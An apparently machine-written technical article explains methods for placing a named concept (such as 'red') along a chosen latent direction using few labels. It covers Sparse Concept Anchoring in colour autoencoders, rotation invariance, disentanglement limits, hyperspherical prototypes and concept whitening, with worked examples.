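# Aligning learned representations to chosen concept directions with few labels

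## What it means to choose a concept's direction before training

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The list computed for an input at a given layer is the input's representation, or latent vector, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. A concept is a property that a person can name and label, such as "red", "striped" or "about biology". Much research on interpreting networks is based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in latent space: the more an input has the property, the further its latent vector extends in that direction. Ordinarily, training determines the direction, and researchers look for it afterwards. In a small family of methods, the designer instead chooses the direction first and uses a few labelled examples to align the concept with it while the network trains.

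### A colour autoencoder

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The input is a colour, written as three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue. An encoder with one hidden layer of 16 units turns the colour into a latent vector of four numbers, the network divides that vector by its length, and a decoder of the same size turns the result back into a colour. The division puts every latent vector on a four-dimensional sphere of radius 1 centred on the origin, so the vectors for different colours can differ only in direction.

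Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are in direction. It is the cosine of the angle between them, and for vectors of length 1 it equals their dot product, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … . It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower its loss. The weights are the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs, and the loss is a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For the autoencoder, the task loss is the squared difference between the input and output colours. A regularizer is an extra term in the loss that penalizes something other than task error.

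Fraser and Wielopolski decided before training that red should lie at (1, 0, 0, 0), along the first of the four coordinates. A target direction is a unit vector chosen in this way. Their method, Sparse Concept Anchoring, adds a regularizer that pulls samples labelled "red" toward the target direction. Fewer than one sample in a thousand had this label. The published experiments cover only colour autoencoders of about this size. In a later post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, Fraser and Wielopolski name transformers, the architecture behind language models, as the most pressing next step.

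### Searching afterwards, or placing beforehand

To find red in an ordinary colour autoencoder, a researcher first trains the model, then collects the latent vectors of red and non-red colours and looks for a direction that separates them. Fitting a linear classifier, for instance, yields a concept activation vector. The search cannot change the latent space, which training has already arranged to suit reconstruction. Red may be entangled with another colour, or it may appear in several places depending on context.

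It is also hard to know when to stop searching for a concept's features. In the post's example, a researcher finds features in a language model that correspond to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplifies them, and the model talks about the bridge more. The features clearly matter, but the researcher still cannot tell whether there are others, or whether suppressing the known ones would completely remove the model's ability to represent the bridge.

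When a concept's direction is chosen before training, the designer knows where red should be and can test whether it is there instead of searching for it. Fraser and Wielopolski also cite earlier evidence that networks lose plasticity early in training, and argue that a structure left unshaped at the start may be hard to change later. This argument motivates the method, but their colour experiments do not test it. The drawback is that a designer who anchors red and later becomes interested in purple still has to search for purple's direction.

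### Why the choice is open

A short calculation shows that placing red at (1, 0, 0, 0) does not reduce the colour autoencoder's accuracy. It would if the network could reconstruct colours more accurately with red elsewhere.

Let R be a rotation matrix. It turns every vector in the space together and leaves lengths and angles alone, and its transpose Rᵀ turns everything back, so that RᵀR is the identity. The decoder begins by multiplying the latent vector z by a matrix of weights W. Now replace z by Rz and W by WRᵀ:

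(WRᵀ)(Rz) = W(RᵀR)z = Wz.

The decoder's first layer and everything after it compute exactly what they did before. The encoder's last operation is also linear, so multiplying its final weights and biases by R makes the encoder produce Rz. The division by length in between doesn't affect this, because a rotation does not change lengths.

In a toy model with two latent coordinates and two output channels, red and green, training might put pure red at (0.6, 0.8) when the designer wants it at (1, 0). The rotation matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) moves it there, a clockwise turn of about 53 degrees.

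| | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector of red | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Latent vector of olive | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Decoder weights for the red channel | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Decoder weights for the green channel | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Decoded red (red, green) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Decoded olive (red, green) | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.6) |
| Cosine similarity of red and olive | 0.8 | 0.8 |

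The rotated network produces the same outputs at any angle, so its task loss is unchanged. Infinitely many networks therefore perform the task equally well but represent red in different directions. Adding a loss term that favors one direction can determine which direction represents red without conflicting with the task.

The last row of the table does not change, because a rotation moves all the colours together. A designer can therefore choose any direction for one concept, but cannot use a rotation to put red and olive at right angles if the network would otherwise give them a cosine similarity of 0.8. That would require a different arrangement of the colours, and training on the task may well work against it. A rotation also cannot bring red colours into one direction if they lie in several unrelated places. The regularizer has to do that by changing what the encoder learns.

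In a four-dimensional space, fixing the direction for red leaves the other three axes free to rotate around it, and training can arrange the remaining colours as the task requires.

### Where the argument is only approximate

The calculation works only if the operations on both sides of the latent vector are linear. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which makes the result depend on the choice of axes. For example, the function that sets negative numbers to zero turns (−0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.6), and the rotation above then gives (0.48, 0.36). Rotating first gives (0, 1), which the function leaves unchanged. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that a fixed function that acts entry by entry commutes with every rotation only if it is linear. Singh studies the updates that training makes to weights, but the same algebra applies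 to activations. In the colour autoencoder, the freedom to rotate is therefore exact for the four-number latent vector but absent inside the hidden layers.

Transformers have a place of the same kind, the residual stream, which is a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to through linear maps. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a transformer with 200 million parameters, replaced its normalization step with one that does not depend on the axes, and rotated every matrix that touches the stream. The test loss barely changed from about 3.02, and different random starting weights made a much larger difference. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers for large models, explains that the same rotation R must be applied to the embeddings, all the layers and the output head.

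*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that this freedom explains how separately trained transformers differ. Under this hypothesis, they compute the same function, but their residual streams are rotated copies of one another. The evidence comes from models no larger than Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards. If it is right, a direction from one training run is of little use in the next without first working out the rotation.

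A subtler complication is that the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can make training depend on the choice of axes. Under plain gradient descent, a network that starts from rotated weights ends as a rotated version of the same network. Adam, a widely used alternative, scales each weight's step using a running average of that weight's squared gradient. Squaring each coordinate before a rotation gives a different result from squaring after it, so Adam's path depends on the axes even where the loss does not. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes rotating a network's parameters, training it, and then undoing the rotation. Gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. Singh made a similar comparison with transformers whose attention weights started out rotated but equivalent.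 With Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention differed by 56 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer in their model had extreme values in 20 to 60 particular coordinates out of 1,280, although large features should spread across many coordinates if the axes are arbitrary. After ruling out normalization and finding strong evidence against rounding error, they suspected the Adam optimizer, but they did not claim to have proved it. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers performed just as well, so the preference for axes looks like a by-product of training rather than a requirement of the task. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam performs worse after random rotations, and worse still as the rotations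 extend from single layers to the whole model. But those rotations mix the weights themselves, which is a more drastic change than rotating the stream between layers.

Fraser and Wielopolski trained with Adam, and every red anchor they report lies on the first axis. A model with a diagonal target could achieve the same task loss, but their experiments don't show whether Adam would reach that solution as easily.

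### What unlabelled data cannot settle

The rotation argument concerns a network whose weights can absorb a change of coordinates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that it is impossible in general for a method to find a natural set of concepts in the data and give each its own coordinate without labels.

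Suppose a few hidden quantities, called factors of variation, generate the data and vary independently. For colours drawn evenly from the full range, the amounts of red, green and blue are such factors. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes a single coordinate. The theorem is that two or more independent factors can always be remixed, in infinitely many ways, into new quantities that have the same joint distribution even though each depends on all the old ones. For the colours, this gives three new quantities, each a blend of red, green and blue, that are also independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Both sets account for the observations equally well, but a representation that separates one set must mix the other, and it is impossible to tell from the colours alone which set is wanted.

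The proof starts by stretching each factor separately until its values follow a bell curve, which makes the cloud of points perfectly round. The next step applies an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or a reflection) with no zero entries, which mixes every coordinate into every other but leaves the round cloud looking the same. The last step undoes the stretching. Because the matrix is applied to the round cloud, the result holds even for a cube of colours, which a direct rotation would visibly tilt.

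*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with infinitely many observations, so more data does not help. An assumption in the model or about the data can help if it favours one account over its rivals. The theorem covers independent factors and otherwise arbitrary data, so it does not rule out success in particular cases, and real data may have structure that such an assumption can exploit. Still, the accompanying experiments were discouraging. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The choice of method explained on average 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels.

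The theorem covers only methods that have nothing but the observations, so it does not apply when some examples also carry labels, which give information about a factor. Once a person has marked some colours as red, a representation in which no coordinate tracks redness no longer fits all the available information. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, and they improved disentanglement with as few as 100 labelled examples. However, they labelled several factors at once. Labelling only red identifies red but leaves the other factors as ambiguous as before, which is acceptable if the designer cares only about red.

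Labels alone identify the concept red, but they do not determine its location in the representation, because the rotation argument still applies. The target direction specifies that location.

### What a known location is good for

When red is assigned a known unit vector v, the dot product z · v measures how strongly a representation z encodes red, so there is no need to fit a classifier. In the colour autoencoder, this dot product is the first coordinate of z.

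Steering means changing the latent vector z while the network runs. To suppress red, one subtracts z's component along v and passes on z − (z · v)v. The weights don't change, so the suppression is reversible. This is convenient for a developer who runs the model, but if the weights are published, anyone who downloads them can leave the subtraction out. For that case, Fraser and Wielopolski permanently remove red by setting to zero the weights that write to and read from its coordinate.

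All of this is limited by how well training places the concept along v. If some of the network's information about red lies outside v, suppression misses it, and if other colours also use v, removal damages them. The second problem occurred in the colour autoencoder, where zeroing red's coordinate also damaged cyan until Fraser and Wielopolski added terms that pushed other colours off the axis.

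## Loss terms that pull labelled examples toward a fixed direction

To bring red to its chosen direction, Fraser and Wielopolski add several regularizers to the task loss. For one training sample, the full loss is

L = L_task + λ_sep Ω_sep + Σ_c ℓ_c λ_c Ω_c.

L_task is the reconstruction error. Each Ω is a regularizer weighted by the λ in front of it. Ω_sep applies to every sample and spreads out the latent vectors. The sum runs over the concepts that the designer wants to place. In the terms that attract samples, ℓ_c is 1 if the sample has the label for concept c and 0 otherwise, so an unlabelled colour contributes nothing to these terms.

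The network processes a batch of 64 colours before each weight update. With so few red labels, one appears on average about once every 18 batches, and most updates include no pull on red. But the Adam optimizer keeps a running average of recent gradients, so a single labelled red continues to influence roughly the next ten updates.

### Normalizing and spreading the latent vectors

The regularizers act on the latent vector after it is scaled to unit length, ẑ = z / ‖z‖. This scaling is a fixed step in the architecture, not a loss term, so it has no weight to tune and training cannot weaken it to improve reconstruction. Scaling removes one degree of freedom, so the latent vector needs four coordinates to represent the three independent numbers that make up a colour.

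Normalization also makes an anchor more effective. The squares of the coordinates of ẑ always add up to 1, so a colour whose first coordinate is 1 must be at exactly (1, 0, 0, 0), and this layer holds no information about it outside that coordinate. The match must be exact, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target still has a component of length 0.14 perpendicular to it.

Latent vectors can still crowd into a small patch of the sphere, where it is hard to intervene on one colour without affecting its neighbours. The separation term discourages this. It is the average, over all pairs of different samples in the batch, of their cosine similarity raised to the power 100:

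Ω_sep = mean over i ≠ j of (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)^100.

| Angle between the two vectors | Cosine similarity | Penalty for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 5° | 0.996 | 0.68 |
| 8° | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 18° | 0.95 | 0.006 |
| 26° | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | 1 |

Orange can therefore lie 26 degrees from red with almost no penalty. If the exponent were 1, the push would be strongest between vectors at right angles, and the term would drive unrelated colours toward opposite sides of the sphere. With an exponent of 100, the push peaks at about 6 degrees and is negligible beyond about 30. It is also zero when two vectors coincide, since there is then no direction in which to separate them. This is harmless when the same colour appears twice in a batch.

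The last row of the table follows from the exponent being even. A cosine similarity of −1 raised to the power 100 is 1, so the term penalizes opposite vectors as heavily as identical ones. An odd exponent would be worse because opposite pairs would lower the loss. But the penalty is as narrow around opposite vectors as it is around identical ones. A colour whose first coordinate is −0.9 lies 26 degrees from the point opposite red and receives almost no penalty. The separation term therefore cannot keep cyan off red's axis, so Fraser and Wielopolski use separate repulsion terms for that.

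### One step of the anchor term

For a sample labelled "red", with target direction v, the anchor term is

Ω_anchor = 1 − ẑ · v.

It is 0 when the sample points along v, 1 at right angles and 2 in the opposite direction.

Take three coordinates for simplicity, with v = (1, 0, 0) and a labelled sample at ẑ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product is 0.6, so the loss is 0.4. Moving the vector along v lowers the loss, but normalization discards any change in length, so only the part of v at right angles to ẑ has an effect:

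v − 0.6 ẑ = (1, 0, 0) − (0.36, 0.48, 0) = (0.64, −0.48, 0).

A step of 0.5 along this vector leads to (0.92, 0.56, 0), which has length 1.08. Dividing by the length gives about (0.85, 0.52, 0), and the loss is now 0.15. Repeating the step gives the following sequence.

| Steps taken | ẑ | Angle to v | Anchor loss | Size of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 53° | 0.40 | 0.80 |
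| 1 | (0.85, 0.52, 0) | 31° | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 2 | (0.96, 0.29, 0) | 17° | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 3 | (0.99, 0.15, 0) | 9° | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The loss is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between ẑ and v, so the size of the pull is its slope, sin θ. The pull therefore weakens as the sample approaches the target. This is useful because the decoder has to distinguish slightly different reds, which it cannot do if they all sit on the same point.

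The pull also fades near the point opposite the target, where the loss is highest. The pull on a red sample 170 degrees from the target is 0.17, the same as at 10 degrees, and at exactly 180 degrees it is zero. Training is unlikely to leave a sample stuck there, because the other loss terms constantly move samples, and even a tiny displacement in any direction lets the pull grow. But a red sample that starts on the far side of the sphere will be slow to leave it.

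### Why unlabelled colours move too

The encoder computes ẑ from the colour, so ẑ cannot move by itself as it did in the example. A training step can only change the encoder's weights, which are used for every colour.

Suppose the encoder were a single matrix A, so that z = Ax for an input colour x. A gradient step that moves the output for x in the direction d adds a multiple of d xᵀ to A. The output for any other colour x′ then moves by the same multiple of d (x · x′). Let x be pure red, (1, 0, 0), with the step size chosen so that red's output moves by d before normalization.

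| Unlabelled colour | Input | x · x′ | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1 | d |
| Dark red | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | half of d |
| White | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | d |
| Cyan | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | none |

One labelled red thus pulls a whole family of colours with it, which is how a few labels can organize a latent space. The row for white shows a drawback. White contains as much red light as red does, so this simple encoder moves it just as far, and the anchor term does not correct that. The task loss has to separate the two again, because the decoder needs to produce different outputs for them, and the separation term helps if they get very close. The real encoder has a hidden layer and biases, so the proportions differ, but a step for one colour still moves the others that rely on the same weights.

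Some readers object to any use of a network's internal representations as a training signal, because a network penalized for representing something may learn to represent it in a form that the penalty misses. Fraser and Wielopolski reply in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* that their method doesn't discourage the network from representing any concept and only influences where it is represented. This is true of the anchor term, whose loss falls as labelled reds become easier to recognize along v. But the anchor term doesn't ensure that red is represented only along v. Although everything in the autoencoder passes through a single latent vector, a network with several routes from input to output could satisfy the anchor term on one route and also represent red on another.

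### Concepts that need more than one direction

A direction suits a property that an input has to a greater or lesser degree. Hue runs in a loop from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red, so no single direction can represent it. Pulling all vivid colours toward one vector would make their representations more alike, which conflicts with the task loss. Two coordinates are enough to represent hue, because a circle fits in a plane.

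Fraser and Wielopolski therefore use a second kind of attraction. The designer reserves a set D of coordinates, an axis-aligned subspace, and the loss is the sum of the squared coordinates outside it:

Ω_subspace = Σ ẑᵢ² over all i not in D.

With D = {1, 2}, a sample at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48, 0) has a loss of 0.48², or about 0.23. A gradient step shrinks the third coordinate, and normalization then enlarges the first two. Every point on the circle (cos φ, sin φ, 0, 0) has zero loss, so the term pulls samples onto the circle without favoring any position on it.

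In some runs, Fraser and Wielopolski applied this term to samples labelled "vibrant", meaning saturated and bright. The hues formed a colour wheel, although the vibrant label didn't distinguish between hues. The wheel could have had any orientation, but the red anchor put red on the first axis. The wheel's mirror image, with yellow and magenta swapped, would still satisfy both terms equally well. The red interventions don't need the vibrant labels, which mainly make the latent space easier to read in a plot.

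Unlike anchoring, reserving a one-dimensional subspace doesn't determine which end of the axis examples go to. With D = {1}, the subspace loss is 1 − ẑ₁², which is zero at both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0), so half the reds could go to one end and half to the other. The anchor term is lowest only at the positive end.

Fraser and Wielopolski also suggest a subspace for concepts whose shape is unknown, though they call this idea speculative. The designer would reserve more coordinates than the concept is likely to need and let training use as many as necessary. A researcher would still have to search for the concept afterwards, but only within those coordinates.

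### Weights that change during training

The terms conflict, and the outcome depends on their relative weights. Fraser and Wielopolski varied the weights over the 1,500 updates of each run and report that they could not find good fixed weights for any of their experiments.

In the model with red and vibrant colours anchored, a high subspace weight helped the colour wheel form. The anchor weight peaked midway through training, rotating the wheel until red reached its target, then fell so that reconstruction had more influence on training. The separation weight was low throughout and dropped almost to zero in the second half. In the model built for permanent removal of red, the repulsion terms dominated at the start and cleared the axis, and the anchor weight became dominant at around update 200. The learning rate, which scales every change to the network's weights, also rose from almost nothing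 to 0.01 within ten updates, climbed to 0.1 by about the halfway point and ended at 0.05.

Each schedule sets the weight at a few updates and interpolates between them. Three or four of these points per regularizer were enough, and the model for permanent removal needed ten in total.

Fraser and Wielopolski suggest that the changing loss helps the optimizer to navigate between competing goals. This could work because a large anchor weight is needed only temporarily. Suppose the other terms push a labelled colour away from v with a constant strength of 0.1. The colour settles where the anchor's pull balances that push, at λ sin θ = 0.1, where λ is the anchor weight and θ is the colour's angle from v. That angle is 30 degrees with a weight of 0.2 and about 6 degrees with a weight of 1. A fixed weight therefore has to be large to hold red in place, but a large weight keeps distorting the reconstruction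 of any colour labelled red, including oranges labelled red by mistake. If the weight is lowered once the whole arrangement has rotated to put red on its axis, reconstruction can recover, and the task loss doesn't push the arrangement back, because rotation leaves that loss unchanged. The reported schedules fit this explanation, but the experiments don't isolate it.

A failed search is weak evidence that no fixed weights would work, particularly since Fraser and Wielopolski tuned by hand, watching plots of the latent space as it evolved and adjusting the schedules accordingly. This is practical with four or five coordinates, which two or three flat plots can show almost completely. A latent space with thousands of coordinates would need some numerical measure in place of plots. Fraser and Wielopolski expect schedules of similar complexity to be enough for language models, but colour experiments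 cannot test this. They also acknowledge that the method lengthened training. Each update takes little more computation than usual, but 96,064 samples is a lot for such a simple network.

### The earlier version of the method

The loss terms developed from a looser set in Fraser's forum post *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*. That version also anchored red in a four-coordinate colour autoencoder, but it had no built-in normalization. A "unitarity" term penalized latent vectors whose length differed from 1, and a "planarity" term penalized vivid colours for using the third and fourth coordinates. An angular repulsion term kept different colours apart. The anchor term measured the Euclidean distance from the latent vector to the target point.

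A straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the inside. For example, the midpoint between (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0, 0) is (0.8, 0.4, 0), which has a length of about 0.89. The Euclidean term therefore pulled labelled samples off the sphere while the unitarity term pushed them back. Fraser says in the post that cosine distance might have been a better choice. If every vector already has length 1, the conflict disappears because the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2 ẑ · v, twice the later anchor loss.

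The latent space changed shape several times during the post's 10,000-update run. All the colours began close to a single point. By about update 200 they had spread into something like the cube of red, green and blue values, which then contorted between updates 800 and 3,000 as the regularizers competed with reconstruction. The space became rounder only around update 5,000, when the weight on unitarity increased, so for the first half of the run anchoring depended on angles measured in a space that was not yet a sphere.

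The version that Fraser and Wielopolski published in workshop proceedings in April 2026 normalizes every vector from the first update, replaces Euclidean distance with cosine distance, and generalizes planarity to any set of reserved coordinates. It carries over Fraser's earlier finding that training on the full range of colours from the start gave more consistent results across different random starting weights than introducing the colours gradually.

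### Fixed targets for every class

Pulling examples toward directions chosen before training is an older idea in image classification, where every training image has a label. *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks* (Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek, 2019) gave each class its own fixed unit vector, called a prototype. The network turns an image into an output vector, and the loss for that image is (1 − cos θ)², where θ is the angle between the output and the prototype of the correct class. The network assigns a new image to the class whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to the output.

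This loss is the square of the anchor term. At an angle θ from the target, its pull has size 2(1 − cos θ) sin θ. At 10 degrees the pull is about 0.005, compared with 0.17 for the anchor term, so outputs that are nearly right barely move. At 170 degrees it is 0.69, again compared with 0.17, so outputs on the wrong side of the sphere move toward the target faster.

Mettes and colleagues chose the prototypes before training the network, spreading them as evenly as possible over the sphere. No exact method for this exists in general, so they started with arbitrary vectors and used gradient descent to reduce each one's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour, rescaling the vectors to length 1 after every update. They then compared the network's results with those of a standard classifier trained with softmax cross-entropy, which learns its own class directions.

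| Training images | Accuracy, learned directions | Accuracy, fixed prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), 500 images per class | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100, between 2 and 200 images per class | 44.2% | 46.4% |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species), about 30 images per class | 43.1% | 47.3% |

The networks are small and old, but the comparison holds other conditions equal, and the results support the idea that the location of a class can be chosen. Fixing all 100 directions did not reduce accuracy, and it helped when examples were scarce or unevenly distributed. Mettes and colleagues still reached 63.0 per cent accuracy when they fit the 100 classes into 25 dimensions.

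However, some fixed layouts work better than others. When Mettes and colleagues used word embeddings of the class names as prototypes, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 65.0 to 57.6 per cent, because the embeddings of related classes lie too close together. But with only five dimensions, placing related classes nearer to each other while keeping the prototypes spread out raised accuracy from 28.7 to 37.0 per cent. With 100 dimensions, the same change lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. *A Coding-Theoretic Analysis of Hyperspherical Prototypical Learning Geometry* (2024) likewise found that accuracy depends on which class gets which prototype as well as on how far apart the prototypes are.

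Fixing directions for 100 class prototypes also fixes the 4,950 angles between them, so it matters which class is assigned to which direction, and some assignments will suit the images better than others. The choice of direction does not matter for a single anchor, because rotating the whole representation can align the concept with any direction without changing the angles between concepts. Sparse Concept Anchoring avoids most of the assignment problem by fixing one direction and leaving the rest of the arrangement to training.

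The pull also plays a different role in the two methods. In a prototype network it is the task loss, and every image contributes to it, whereas in the colour autoencoder it is a side condition on a few samples, and reconstruction mainly shapes the space. A prototype network can map all the images of a class to one vector because it only has to output the class, but an autoencoder that did this to all its reds could no longer reproduce their different shades. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) analyses a loss whose optimum collapses each class in this way. The network learns the class directions instead of being given them. At the optimum, every vector in a class coincides with the class's direction, and the directions form a regular simplex, in which every pair has the same angle.

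A layout that depends on the full list of classes must also change when the list does. In a regular simplex, three classes lie 120 degrees apart and four lie about 109 degrees apart, so adding a fourth class moves at least some of the original three. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) describes how the old directions rotate when an updated model has more classes, and derives a linear transformation that realigns them. In Sparse Concept Anchoring, the designer sets each target direction separately, so adding an anchor for another concept does not move red's target, but the designer has to choose the angle between the anchors.

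## Rotating a representation so that concepts fall on chosen axes

Sparse Concept Anchoring trains the encoder to map red to its target. A designer can instead follow the encoder with a rotation matrix that aligns a concept's examples with a chosen coordinate. The labelled examples then determine only the rotation.

### Trained word vectors

In *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016) rotated word embeddings, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that an earlier model had computed for each word from the contexts in which it appears. They arbitrarily reserved coordinate 1 for sentiment, 11 for concreteness and 21 for frequency, then looked for an orthogonal matrix Q that moves each property to its coordinate.

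For sentiment, they started with a list of words labelled positive or negative. Let u be a word's first coordinate after multiplication by Q. The loss is

−α Σ |u_v − u_w| (pairs with different labels) + (1 − α) Σ |u_v − u_w| (pairs with the same label).

Lowering the loss separates positive words from negative ones along the first coordinate and draws words with the same label together. A gradient step usually leaves Q slightly stretched. After each step, Rothe and colleagues therefore factored Q as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S contains the stretching factors, and replaced Q with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

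The sentiment coordinate achieved a Kendall's τ of 0.654 in a public competition task that involved ranking words and phrases by sentiment, compared with 0.626 for the competition's winner. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. With only 77 labelled words, the coordinate still scored 0.627, and about 300 were enough for high performance in a separate test. A single coordinate also predicted sentiment about as well as a larger subspace.

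In the English news embeddings, the frequency coordinate scored lower than the sentiment coordinate (0.361 versus 0.622). Rothe and colleagues suggest that the embeddings contain little information about frequency, and a rotation can only move information that is already there.

Rothe and colleagues also assumed that their three properties were uncorrelated. As with red and olive, a rotation could not have changed the angles between the properties' directions.

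### Whitening first

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) adds a step that does change the angles. Its module replaces one batch normalization layer in an image classifier. Batch normalization shifts and scales each coordinate separately, which can leave coordinates strongly correlated. If the latent vectors form a long, thin cloud, those for unrelated concepts can point in nearly the same direction. All of the vectors do so if the cloud is far from the origin.

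Whitening removes both problems. Let μ be the mean latent vector and Σ the covariance matrix, whose entries measure how each pair of coordinates varies together. The whitened vector is

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

Every coordinate of ψ(z) has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated. In other words, the covariance matrix is the identity, I. Multiplying the whitened vectors by Qᵀ, for any orthogonal Q, changes their covariance to QᵀIQ, which is still I. Whitening therefore leaves the rotation open, and Chen and colleagues choose it using labelled examples of each concept. The j-th column of Q, written q_j, is the axis for concept j, and the objective is to maximize

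Σ_j (mean of q_j · ψ(z) over the examples of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I.

The module outputs Qᵀψ(z), whose j-th coordinate is the activation of concept j. Unlike the word-vector loss, which depends only on distances, this objective specifies which end of the axis the examples should go to.

### A rotation by hand

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, each with variance 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. One valid whitening matrix W has rows (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75). The designer wants "airplane" on the first axis and "bed" on the second.

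| | Mean after centring | After whitening | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | (1.3, 1.5) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Bed | (−0.1, 1.3) | (−0.4, 1) | (0.28, 1.04) |
| Cosine similarity of the two | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

To find the rotation, write the axes as q₁ = (cos θ, sin θ) and q₂ = (−sin θ, cos θ). The objective is then

(0.6 cos θ + 0.8 sin θ) + (0.4 sin θ + cos θ) = 1.6 cos θ + 1.2 sin θ.

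The objective is largest when tan θ = 1.2 / 1.6, at an angle of about 37 degrees, where cos θ = 0.8 and sin θ = 0.6. It rises from 1.6 with no rotation to 2 at this angle.

Neither concept ends up exactly on its axis, because whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated over the whole data set but doesn't guarantee that the means of two concepts are at right angles. When they aren't, the rotation finds the best overall fit to both axes.

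### Learning the rotation during training

During training, the network processes batches from the main task and updates its ordinary weights while Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches, it processes examples of each concept, and only Q changes. No image needs both a task label and a concept label.

The Q step has to keep the matrix orthogonal. Let G be the gradient, whose j-th column is minus the mean whitened activation of concept j. Chen and colleagues compute A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ and update Q by the Cayley transform,

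Q_new = (I + ηA/2)⁻¹ (I − ηA/2) Q,

where η is the step size. Since Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of the factor in front of Q is also its inverse. That factor is therefore a rotation, and rotating an orthogonal matrix gives another orthogonal matrix.

The example starts with Q = I. The columns of G are (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.4, −1), so A has rows (0, 1.2) and (−1.2, 0). With η = 5/9, the Cayley transform gives the 37-degree rotation found above. An ordinary gradient step of the same size would give columns of length 1.41 and 1.57 that are no longer perpendicular. In practice, a search chooses η at each update, and averaging G over several updates reduces the noise from small batches.

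For fixed whitened examples, the objective as written also has a direct solution, UVᵀ from the factorization of the matrix of concept means. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) uses it to match whitened coordinates to measured variables. In image classifiers, however, each coordinate of a convolutional layer is a map of values across the image. Chen and colleagues reduce the map to one number by taking the maximum in each small region and averaging the results. Taking a maximum is not linear, so the direct solution no longer applies.

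Unlike anchoring, where a labelled red updates the encoder's weights in the colour autoencoder, this method uses a labelled airplane to update only Q. The encoder can adapt to the new axes during the task steps, but nothing directly trains it to bring scattered airplane representations together.

### Accuracy and separation

Chen and colleagues started with classifiers trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They replaced one batch normalization layer with concept whitening and trained for one more epoch (one pass through the data). They took the concepts from the 80 object categories in MS COCO, another photograph collection, and cropped each object from its image. Each run aligned three randomly chosen concepts.

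| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

All the differences are under one percentage point. Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine in ResNet18 lowered accuracy by less than half a point. But these experiments used all the MS COCO images for each chosen category, so they don't show whether a few labels would be enough.

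To measure how well the concepts separate, Chen and colleagues used two quantities. The inter-concept similarity d_pq is the average cosine similarity between an example of concept p and an example of concept q. The intra-concept similarity d_pp is the same average within one concept. The normalized ratio divides one by the other:

d_pq / √(d_pp d_qq).

One experiment compared three versions of ResNet18 on seven concepts at the sixteenth layer. One version kept batch normalization and added a loss that trained the first few coordinates to classify the concepts.

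| Version | Average inter-concept similarity | Average normalized ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Batch normalization with concept classification loss | about 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 |

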